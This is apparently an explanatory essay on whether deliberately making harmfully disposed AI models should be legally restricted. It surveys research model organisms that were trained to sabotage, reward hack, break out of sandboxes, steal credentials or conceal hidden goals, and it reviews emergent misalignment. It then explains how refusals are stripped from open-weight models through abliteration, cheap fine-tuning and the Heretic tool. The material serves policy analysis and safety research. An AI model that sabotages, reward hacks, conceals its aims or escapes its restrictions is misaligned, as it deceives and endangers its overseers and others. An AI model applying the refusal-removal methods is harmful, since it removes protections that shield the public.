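# Should Deliberately Creating Harmfully Disposed AI Models Be Legally Restricted?

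## What a harmfully disposed model is and what a law could forbid

A harmfully disposed AI model is one that somebody has deliberately changed so that it tends to cause harm or to help anyone who asks for help causing it. Most large developers train their models to refuse requests for, say, a working computer virus. But safety researchers build harmfully disposed models to study how bad behaviour arises and whether tests can detect it. Hobbyists and firms remove the refusals from models that others have published, and criminals tune models to write scam messages.

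Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes nearly everywhere, whatever tool the criminal uses. The open question is whether the law should also restrict making or sharing the model itself, before anyone is harmed. The answer depends a good deal on what someone does to a model to make it harmful, which is less than one might think.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights to improve its performance, and this is repeated over a vast number of examples. The model's response to a question about nerve gas, for example, follows from its weights and not from code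 someone wrote for that question, so a person who can alter the weights can alter the behaviour.

Training has two main stages, which differ greatly in cost. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a small, chosen set of data, such as X-ray images for a model intended for radiology. This can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. So someone can make a harmfully disposed model by fine-tuning one that another developer has already paid to build.

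Refusals come from that last stage too. Human raters score a model's answers, training rewards the answers they prefer, and the model learns to decline certain requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes this kind of training from removing the dangerous capability itself, which it says "has so far remained elusive technically". So a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well still be able to explain it. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current methods only reinforce "shallow behavioral dispositions".

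How the developer releases the model determines what outsiders can do about any of this. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through a website or programming interface can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, then run and alter it on their own machine, where the developer can't see what they do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will put off casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

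Open weights also let a university study a model's internals, a clinic keep patient data on its own computers, and a small language community adapt a model to its language when the developer hasn't. They all depend on the same freedom to alter weights that the hobbyist uses to remove refusals. A law on altering models would cover them too unless its drafters took care to exclude them.

### Disposition, capability, accident and misuse

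Disposition here means what a model tends to do when it has the chance, and capability means what it is able to do. Two models can have the same capabilities but different dispositions, just as a locksmith and a burglar may be equally good at picking locks.

Models with similar capabilities can differ in their disposition to cause harm. *VirtualCrime* (2026) ran models through simulated crimes and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly identical at carrying out individual steps but differed widely in their propensity for excessive harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to dangerous tools and found general capability "largely decoupled" from the tendency to misuse them. It also found that OpenAI's o3 showed a harmful propensity of 2.2% under standard tests and o4-mini 7.8%, but that models with rates this low reached as high as 59.3% under pressure. This complicates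 drafting a statute, because a disposition varies in degree and with circumstances. A court deciding whether a model "tends" to cause harm would have to ask how often it does so and under what conditions.

An investigator also cannot rely on asking the model. The usual safety tests describe a scenario and grade the model's reply, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such replies are a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. *VirtualCrime* also suggests this, since both Claude models refused at high rates when interrogated after the simulated crimes, even though they had behaved so differently during them.

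The distinction between capability and disposition is still useful, because a law based on capability alone would cover ordinary models with a lot of chemistry knowledge and miss a small, weak model that somebody had tuned to write romance scams. Regulators already treat the two separately. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for example, puts offensive hacking on a list of capabilities and "lawlessness" on a separate list of propensities.

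The word "deliberately" in the definition excludes accidents, which are common. Researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to act against what people intend or value, and usually nobody meant it to. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Fine-tuning can go wrong in a similar way. Training a model to write insecure computer code has produced bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, and Tse and colleagues note that even harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals. A small business that fine-tunes a model on harmless data may therefore end up with a model similar to one that a hobbyist made harmful on purpose. The business and the hobbyist differ in what they intended, and it might not be possible to tell from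 the weights which of them made the model.

Misuse is different again, because the user does wrong without changing the model. A user may talk an ordinary model into helping with a crime by rephrasing the request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. A user may also type in a long instruction to play a villain, which steers the model only while it remains in the input and doesn't change the weights.

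The standard categories of AI risk don't quite cover a deliberately harmful model. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A man who tunes a model for fraud and then commits fraud with it is both developer and user, and the model does what he wants in both roles. His conduct is misuse if "the developer" means the company that trained the original model, but neither misuse nor misalignment if it means whoever trained the model last. The paper does not claim that its categories are exhaustive. Much of the argument about regulation concerns which of these parties a law should focus on.

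The definition also covers some models with legitimate uses. Developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which follows instructions and rarely or never refuses. The European code calls for evaluators to get access to such a version where one exists, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If a developer has deliberately trained a model to help with anything, it is harmfully disposed in the sense used here, however carefully the developer guards it, because the term describes the model's behavior and doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong.

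### The phishing drill

Phishing means sending emails that trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive data. Companies often send fake phishing emails to their own staff to find out who clicks and to teach them not to. Alignment researchers have argued over whether a model is misaligned if a company's security team fine-tunes it to be very good at writing these emails.

One answer is no. Boucher quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, on which an AI is aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The model that writes phishing emails for the security team is aligned in this sense, because the team wants the emails and the definition doesn't require the model to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from much the same narrow definition and draw an uncomfortable conclusion from it. A fully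 aligned system will work towards bad outcomes if the people it serves have bad goals, so on this view the swindler's model is aligned too.

One objection to the narrow definition is that if a model counts as aligned whenever it does what its trainer wanted, nobody can make a misaligned model on purpose, yet some safety researchers say they do. Defenders of the definition can reply that alignment depends on who H is, and that the person the model is supposed to serve need not be its trainer. For example, an experimenter might deliberately create a model that obeys a simulated boss throughout training and then turns on the boss at the first opportunity. That model does what the experimenter wanted but is misaligned with the boss. The phishing model doesn't turn on anyone it is supposed to serve, so it still counts as aligned under the narrow definition.

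The other answer is that it can be. Bengio and colleagues define alignment more loosely, as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which they say may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The drill is acceptable by society's norms, but fine-tuning has not taught the model to write emails only for drills. If a thief copied the weights, the model would write the same emails for the thief, which is a bad tendency by the norms of society as a whole.

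Both answers seem defensible, because they measure the model against different people. But the ambiguity would cause trouble if a legislature used the word "misaligned" in a criminal statute. A narrow reading would miss the swindler, whose model does what its owner wants, while a broad one could cover the security team. The definition of a harmfully disposed model avoids this dispute, but it covers the drill model if that model will write phishing emails for anyone who asks. Any excuse for the security team would then have to come from elsewhere in the law.

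### Acts and states of mind

Criminal offences usually combine an act with the person's state of mind at the time. A law could plausibly forbid four acts involving AI models.

Making a harmfully disposed model means fine-tuning a model or editing its weights, which someone can do unobserved on a private computer. Possessing one means having the file, and those who have it may include a hosting company that has never looked at it and a researcher who downloaded it to study it. Supplying one includes selling it, giving it away and posting it online. A drafter would also have to decide whether supplying includes running a website that lets customers use the model without receiving the weights. Using one means running it for some purpose, and if that purpose is fraud or extortion, it is already an offence.

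Making it an offence to create a harmfully disposed model gives the authorities a chance to act before there are victims, but it also covers people who would never have hurt anyone. A law that applies only to harmful use avoids that unfairness, but if the model's weights have been openly released, copies can no longer be recalled by the time the law applies. This is the main reason to restrict supply. It is a weaker reason to restrict creation, because a model that never leaves its maker's computer can still be deleted.

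The mental element of an offence is what a person must have intended, known or recklessly ignored to be guilty. Legal systems word these differently, but many share a rough scale. A person acts with purpose when they aim for the result, and with knowledge when they are aware that it is practically certain, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly when they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. Some offences are strict liability, meaning the act alone is enough for guilt. If making a model without refusals were a strict liability offence, a small business could be convicted because its harmless fine-tuning accidentally wore the refusals down.

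Whom an offence covers depends on what its mental element applies to. Researchers who train a model to deceive intend the model to deceive, but they don't intend anyone outside the experiment to be deceived. An offence of "intentionally making a deceptive model" would cover them, but an offence of "making a deceptive model with intent that it be used to defraud" would not. Cases in the middle of the scale are harder. Someone who posts a stripped model for thousands of strangers may be quite sure that a few of them will do harm with it, without being able to name one or wanting it to happen. If the poster honestly believes that the good uses outweigh the bad, lawyers could argue that this is knowledge, recklessness or neither.

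### Five test cases

Five invented examples will serve to try out each law and proposal in turn.

- A: A laboratory trains a model with a hidden harmful behaviour, to see whether its safety tests can find it, and keeps the weights in-house.
- B: The laboratory publishes those weights so that other researchers can repeat and extend the work.
- C: A hobbyist strips the refusals from an open-weight model and posts the result free of charge.
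- D: A firm sells the same stripped model to security testers, who attack their clients' systems with the clients' permission.
- E: A seller tunes a model for fraud and markets it to criminals.

The weights in A and B are identical, and so is the laboratory's reason for making them. In A an outsider would have to steal the weights to misuse them, whereas in B the laboratory has permanently given up control of them, and "other researchers" in practice means anyone who downloads the file. The hobbyist and the firm also offer the same model. The firm can check who its customers are and refuse some of them, which the hobbyist cannot do after posting the file publicly. But the firm is making money from the model, and some people will think a sale deserves closer control than a gift. There is almost no difficulty in establishing the fraud seller's state of mind, because the seller states the purpose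 in the advertisement.

The person most to blame may not create the most danger, though. The seller in E clearly has the worst intentions of the five, but may have produced a clumsy model that helps a few dozen scammers write better emails. The hobbyist in C may wish nobody any harm and still give anyone with the hardware to run it a far more capable model that refuses nothing. A legislator who thinks criminal law is for punishing bad intentions would start with E, while one who worries mainly about irreversible releases might start with C and would at least have to consider B.

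## Research models trained to misbehave

Real laboratories deliberately train harmful behaviours into models, as the laboratories in cases A and B do. Safety researchers call the result a model organism, meaning a model given a known fault so that they can study it, much as biologists study fruit flies. Some of these models never leave the company that made them, while others are on public websites where anyone can download them.

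### The case for building them

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out the argument for training models to misbehave. They worried most that a model might behave well during training only so that its developer would release it, and then pursue some other goal, or that it might cheat whenever nobody was checking. They had almost no evidence about either failure, and ordinary testing was unlikely to provide any, because a model that is very good at deceiving people will also pass their tests.

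To find out how well a test detects faults in models, researchers need models they already know are faulty, and the surest way to get them is to make them. Suppose a laboratory tests a new model for hidden goals and finds none. The model may have none, or the test may have missed them. But if the laboratory first trains hidden goals into twelve other models and the test detects them in ten, a clean result on the new model is some evidence that it has no hidden goals.

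Hubinger and colleagues proposed starting with crude demonstrations and making them steadily more realistic. In the crudest, researchers train or instruct a model to betray its users, which proves only that it can. A demonstration is more informative if the fault appears without being deliberately trained, at first in conditions that favour it and later in normal training. The worst case is a fault that appears even though the developer was training against it. How much researchers must do to produce a fault gives a rough idea of how far away the real problem is.

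Hubinger and colleagues also hoped that undeniable examples of misaligned AI would win support for restrictions that AI companies would otherwise find too costly, just as scientific agreement that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer made an international treaty possible. They added that the research would be useful whatever it found, since difficulty in making such models would be evidence that alignment is easier than expected.

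That last claim is too generous. Researchers who fail to produce a fault may have picked the wrong method. If they succeed by training the fault in directly, they have learned little about whether it would arise by itself. Researchers who want to persuade people also have a reason to build whatever looks most frightening. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of a well-known blackmail experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers". That experiment put a model in a contrived scenario and didn't involve training a bad one, but researchers who do train bad models face the same temptation.

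Hubinger and colleagues accept that a fault introduced deliberately may differ from one that arises naturally, so a fix for the first might not work on the second. They propose making many model organisms by different methods and trusting only the findings that hold across them. This is sensible, but it requires many badly behaved models.

### Hidden behaviours and the audits that look for them

The best-known early example is "Sleeper Agents", which Hubinger and many co-authors published in January 2024. They trained models to act maliciously in secret and then gave them safety training, which did not remove the behaviour. This was a crude demonstration in the sense above, because the researchers had trained the behaviour in themselves, and it isn't evidence of how often models become deceptive on their own. But it showed that developers can't assume safety training will fix a deceptive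 model, which researchers could learn only by testing a model they knew was deceptive. A few months later, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers found that a simple detector could be used to predict from the models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score answers during training in place of human raters, and reward models have biases. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,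 2026). The teams could not have been scored on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what hidden objectives it has, if any.

One model is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues made more. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are almost comic, such as becoming drastically more peppy as the conversation goes on. Others are more serious. One version subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another presents fake solutions to impossible programming problems as real ones.

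The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4 as having it. The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them easy to audit, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it, again using two methods. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

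An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that inspected the model's internals helped with some models but never matched the best conversational tools. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from transcripts and then received explicit penalties for admitting it. On these, the average success rate was 22.2%, and hardly any tool improved on ordinary conversation.

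An auditing method can therefore work well on one kind of model organism and be useless on another, so a laboratory that tested it only on the first would be falsely reassured. These figures may also overstate how well auditors perform, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, a behaviour implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely.

Anthropic has also trained models to misbehave so that it could test the audits it runs on its products before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two benign versions and gave all five to a researcher who does the same job in real audits. He had two hours and an automated auditing agent, and correctly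 judged whether each version was a saboteur.

The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Some of the roughly 2,100 test transcripts it produced contained open statements of intent to sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised the whole batch. A company was relying on this safety procedure, and the researchers found the defect, which is fixable, because they knew which models were saboteurs. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result provides little evidence about models that conceal sabotage.

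### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The researchers in all of these experiments chose the fault, but Betley and colleagues got one they had not chosen. In 2025 they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model also gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

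A second version of the experiment suggests that the apparent purpose of the insecure code mattered more than the code itself. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions it was asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was only 6%, though that is still far too high for a product.

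Turner and colleagues made the effect easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and produced misaligned models with as few as half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. They also made the change to the model smaller by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called an adapter. For a grid of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns, the adapter has *r*(*m* + *n*) adjustable numbers in place of *mn*, where *r*, the rank, can be as low as 1. In a square grid 5,120 wide, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 numbers and the full grid has about 26 million. They found that a single rank-1 adapter could be enough to produce a misaligned model.

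A file that small, attached to a model that anyone can download, can change the model's behaviour from ordinary to broadly harmful. A law that defines "making a model" as requiring large computing resources would not cover creating such a file.

Later work has made the finding look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed the effect consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Nadaf found that insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than the security-course version in a model with 14 billion weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to apparently trivial features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the lengths of the responses turned out to explain most of the improvement.

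Differences in the training data help reconcile these results. Training on bad advice seems to cause broad misalignment in small models where training on bad code does not. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on the three advice datasets, and between 27% and 35% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This is perhaps unsurprising, because bad medical advice is closer to general ill will than a careless line of code is.

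The misbehaviour also varies in kind. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ considerably in which behaviours they showed. A regulator who set a single threshold for overall misalignment would treat these models as equivalent.

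Having these models let researchers look for the cause of the misbehavior and a remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and found that models usually learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven runs that produced misbehavior, the trainers could have avoided it by stopping early, losing a tenth or less of the task performance. This finding is useful to a small business that fine-tunes a model and means no harm.

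Nadaf had the model read identical text twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. When he blocked the matching patterns throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added the patterns to a model that had never had bad training, misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4%. So the ordinary model apparently already contains some of what makes the fine-tuned model misbehave. Blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition. These results come from one model, but if they hold more widely, repairing a harmfully disposed model will be harder than preventing one.

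### A model that learned to cheat

The most realistic recent model organism comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). Developers train models by giving them tasks and rewarding success, but models sometimes find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, such as tampering with the program that marks their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic tries to remove opportunities for it, but Qi and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that they knew to be hackable, without training it to attack anyone.

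In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It did so even after describing those systems as real. The version from before the reward hacking never made an unauthorised attack. When there was no score to maximise, Hacker-Opus behaved well, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary alignment tests therefore gave little indication of a problem.

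The experiment bears on incidents in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. Investigating the incidents alone could establish what the models did but not why. Comparing a model trained with the suspected cause to a version trained without it is about as close as anyone can get to a controlled test. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only a plausible contributor, which seems right because they deliberately picked hackable tasks.

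Earlier work of this sort has changed how a commercial model is trained. In a previous Anthropic study, models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned more broadly, but telling them during training that the hacking was acceptable almost eliminated the broader misalignment. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic now uses this technique on Claude. The company said at the time of the study that standard tests could still detect the misaligned models but might not as models became more capable, and such tests now largely fail to detect the misalignment in Hacker-Opus.

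### Whether the weights had to be published

Making these models and publishing them are separate decisions, and the case for making them is stronger than the case for publishing them. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs and Hacker-Opus are versions of Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. Both experiments produced their main results without outsiders having a copy of the models. GPT-4o's weights are also closed, yet Schreiber and Goldstein were able to repeat the original experiment on it.

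In some cases, researchers needed only another team's training data to build their own model organisms. Haseeb and Tahir trained theirs on Turner and colleagues' datasets, using roughly 5,000 to 6,000 examples for each organism. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes researchers training models on Betley and colleagues' insecure code to compare several proposed remedies.

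Published weights do have advantages. Two training runs on the same data can produce different results. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly misaligned in one run but not in the other. When two laboratories disagree about whether an auditing tool works, it therefore helps a great deal if both have tried it on the same model. Retraining 56 models with 70 billion weights each is also beyond many university groups. Some experiments also require direct access to the weights, which a chat window doesn't provide. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, replaced individual components of the misaligned models with the original ones.

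For reasons like these, Anthropic researchers released a copy of Marks and colleagues' model in December 2025. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* explains that they rebuilt it on Llama and published the model and its training data because they thought auditing research needed more public model organisms. The researchers add that the model resists attempts to expose it through conversation alone, which makes it a useful challenge for new methods. Sheshadri and colleagues also released all their models and data. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, an account called auditing-agents lists 154 models, many with names that match AuditBench's behaviours.

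Publishing the weights was close to necessary for AuditBench, which was meant to give everyone the same benchmark, but only a convenience for the emergent misalignment research. Withholding the weights while publishing the data has a limited effect, because anyone with the data, the public base model and enough computing power can make a very similar model. A rule that allowed publishing the data but not the weights would therefore mainly slow down people with small budgets.

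A laboratory could also lend its models to researchers it has vetted, or run outsiders' experiments on its own machines. If the model were dangerous, either arrangement would suit case B better than open release. But both would let the laboratory decide who checks its work, which is a drawback when the laboratory sells AI.

### Accident, theft and reuse

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues discussed the danger of their own proposal to train misbehaving models. They intended to fine-tune existing models rather than pre-train more powerful ones, and they recommended doing each experiment on the earliest and smallest model that could show the fault. As long as nobody released these models, they thought, the remaining risk was that a model might influence its makers directly or escape its data centre. They considered the models of the time too weak to do either, and noted that the best ones still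 failed a test of their ability to replicate on their own.

Two parts of this are now out of date. Anthropic's own researchers now release model organisms, and the models are no longer weak: Hacker-Opus can carry out a long computer attack, at least in simulation. Hubinger and colleagues said that their answers would need to be reconsidered after some progress, and that time appears to have come.

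A mundane mistake could cause an accident. In one simulation, Qi and colleagues told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet when it did not. The reverse happened by accident in the 2026 incidents, when Anthropic told ordinary Claude models that they were in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The same misconfiguration with Hacker-Opus would give internet access to a model that has shown it is ready to attack systems it describes as real. Someone could also mix up two files and use a model trained for sabotage to work on the company's code.

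The main protection in these experiments is to keep the model away from anything it could damage. Qi and colleagues ran their attack scenarios in simulation. To measure how often their saboteur models misbehaved when coding, Treutlein and colleagues had them redo a single step from recorded sessions, so a command to delete files was only text in a transcript. Researchers can also choose a fault that would do little harm outside the laboratory, such as the flattery in AuditBench.

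A fault trained into a model may spread beyond the behavior researchers intended. Treutlein and colleagues trained models to sabotage Anthropic and included ordinary responses to unrelated work in the training, but the models also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to the company. Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case of the same problem. A laboratory that trains a model to have one mild fault should check it for others.

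Theft matters mostly for models whose weights are otherwise secret. A thief who took one of the Claude saboteurs would get a misbehaving model, but also most of what makes Claude capable. Those capabilities are probably the greater loss, because the thief could easily add the misbehaviour later. Such an organism therefore needs at least the security that the laboratory gives its best models, but researchers who make many experimental copies may guard them less carefully than the product. Theft matters little if the organism is based on Llama, since the thief could download Llama anyway.

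The risk of reuse depends on what the model organism adds to models that are already available. A fraudster gains almost nothing from a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. A published model trained to deceive people and deny doing so might be more useful, and so might the method for stopping a model from admitting what it does. Sheshadri and colleagues released that method along with the models. Auditors need it to make their tests realistic, but someone could also use it to sell a secretly biased chatbot. This seems a more serious worry than people downloading the models.

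### Contamination of later training data

Developers train new models on text from the internet, which includes papers about misbehaving AI, news stories about those papers and, increasingly, the datasets that researchers publish with the papers. A new model might learn from these that AI systems misbehave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most writing about AI filtered out. The remaining two got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each version to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. They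 had generated matching documents for some of these scenarios and held back the rest.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of bad AI had a modest effect, but none on the held-back scenarios. The stories of good AI had a large effect that carried over to the held-back scenarios. The models chose between two options, so choosing at random would have scored 50%.

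These figures describe the models before they were trained to be helpful and safe. After that training, the version with extra stories of bad AI behaved slightly better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later. But they also report that other ways of adding such documents left a lasting increase in misalignment. The test was also a questionnaire, and a model's answers may not match how it would act.

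This evidence offers weak support for a case against model organisms. Writing about AI in the ordinary web text already made a difference of 14 percentage points, and that writing includes science fiction, journalism and warnings from people who have never trained a model. Tice and colleagues wrote roughly 7 million documents depicting bad behaviour, which added another 6 points. A law against making harmfully disposed models would leave almost all such writing untouched, and a law against the writing itself would be censorship on a very large scale. Developers could more easily address the problem by adding good examples.

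The models could do more damage than the writing if other developers train on their outputs. Anthropic summarises a 2025 study in which a model trained on aligned-looking reasoning from a misaligned model could become misaligned too. A filter that searches for alarming content would miss such text, so laboratories that publish transcripts from these models have good reason to label them clearly, allowing other developers to exclude them from training data.

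### Whether making such a model could wrong it

Hubinger and colleagues answered five objections to their programme in 2023, but they did not include harm to the model. Most people would say that it doesn't belong on the list. If nothing can go well or badly for a model, then training it to lie doesn't wrong it, and any objection to the practice must rest on its effects on people.

Much depends, then, on whether models have interests, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. On one view, only a being that can feel has interests. There is no agreed way to find out whether a model feels anything, and asking it helps little because its answers come from training on human writing. Training can also make a model's answers about itself false, as with the AuditBench models, which were trained to deny facts about their own behaviour. On another view, having goals that can be frustrated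 is enough. Model organisms are fairly strong candidates by that standard. Anthropic says that its rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model has "internalized its misaligned objective", and many of these experiments are meant to give a model a lasting aim.

If a model does have interests, it has several grounds for complaint about this research. Researchers give it aims that they intend to thwart, train it not to admit to those aims, provoke it thousands of times and may then delete it. AuditBench alone involves more than 11,000 interrogations, with 16 attempts for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools. Treutlein and colleagues trained one of their saboteur models on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after witnessing unethical conduct there. Doing the same to a person would mean giving them a false grievance and then testing whether they acted on it.

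One reply is that a misaligned model need not be unhappy. Researchers design these experiments to make models harmful to others, which is different from making the models themselves badly off. A model that flatters everyone might be as well off as one that doesn't, if either can be well off at all.

Another reply draws on what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. This particular model would not have existed without the experiment, so unless its existence is worse than nothing, it is hard to say how creating it made it worse off. The argument works best for a model trained from scratch. Research models usually start as copies of an existing model, so perhaps someone already existed whom the fine-tuning changed for the worse. But the original file still runs as before, whereas altering a person's or animal's character leaves no unaltered original, so our ordinary ideas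 about harm don't fit this case well.

It is also unclear who the victim would be. Anthropic has discussed a view on which Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI generates. Nadaf's finding that patterns for a reckless speaker exist before any bad training fits that view. If the view is right, the researchers may have called up a different character rather than corrupted the original one. Whether a character can have interests, or only the system that produces it can, remains an open question.

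Animal research offers a partial guide. Many people who think mice can suffer still accept experiments on them when the benefit is large, provided researchers use no more animals than they need and spare them avoidable pain. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that models have interests could similarly ask researchers to run fewer copies for less time and to simulate distress only for a scientific reason. Keeping a model's weights instead of deleting them might be another precaution, but stored weights could be stolen.

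None of this is very clearly specific to harmfully disposed models. Developers of ordinary models also give them aims, suppress some of their tendencies and eventually retire them. If this can wrong a model, a company that trains a polite assistant is as much at fault as a laboratory that trains a saboteur, and a law meant to protect models would have to cover both.

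## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Most people who make harmfully disposed models download a model that someone else has published and remove its refusals, like the hobbyist in case C and the firm in case D. They aren't doing safety research. Unlike Anthropic's saboteurs, the resulting model hasn't been trained to deceive or attack anyone. It helps whoever is using it, and how much harm that does depends on what the model can do and what its users could have got elsewhere.

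### Why refusals come off

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the filters the developer could run on its own servers. The only protection left is the model's training to refuse, whose effects are just numbers in the downloaded file.

Those effects are surprisingly easy to isolate. While a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether an open-weight chat model refused depended largely on a single direction in this space. If someone edits the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction, it mostly stops refusing and keeps most of its other abilities. This edit is called abliteration, and *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) describes it as the standard recipe for popular "uncensored" models.

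Fine-tuning can also remove most of a model's refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

Abliteration at first required some expertise, because the person doing it had to find the right direction and write code to remove it. In late 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the whole process with a single command. The *Financial Times* tried it in May 2026 with Alice, an AI security company. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, the newspaper's journalist removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Weidmann said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

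Removing refusals from larger models costs more, and the results are less predictable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai. That is still a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

### What else changes

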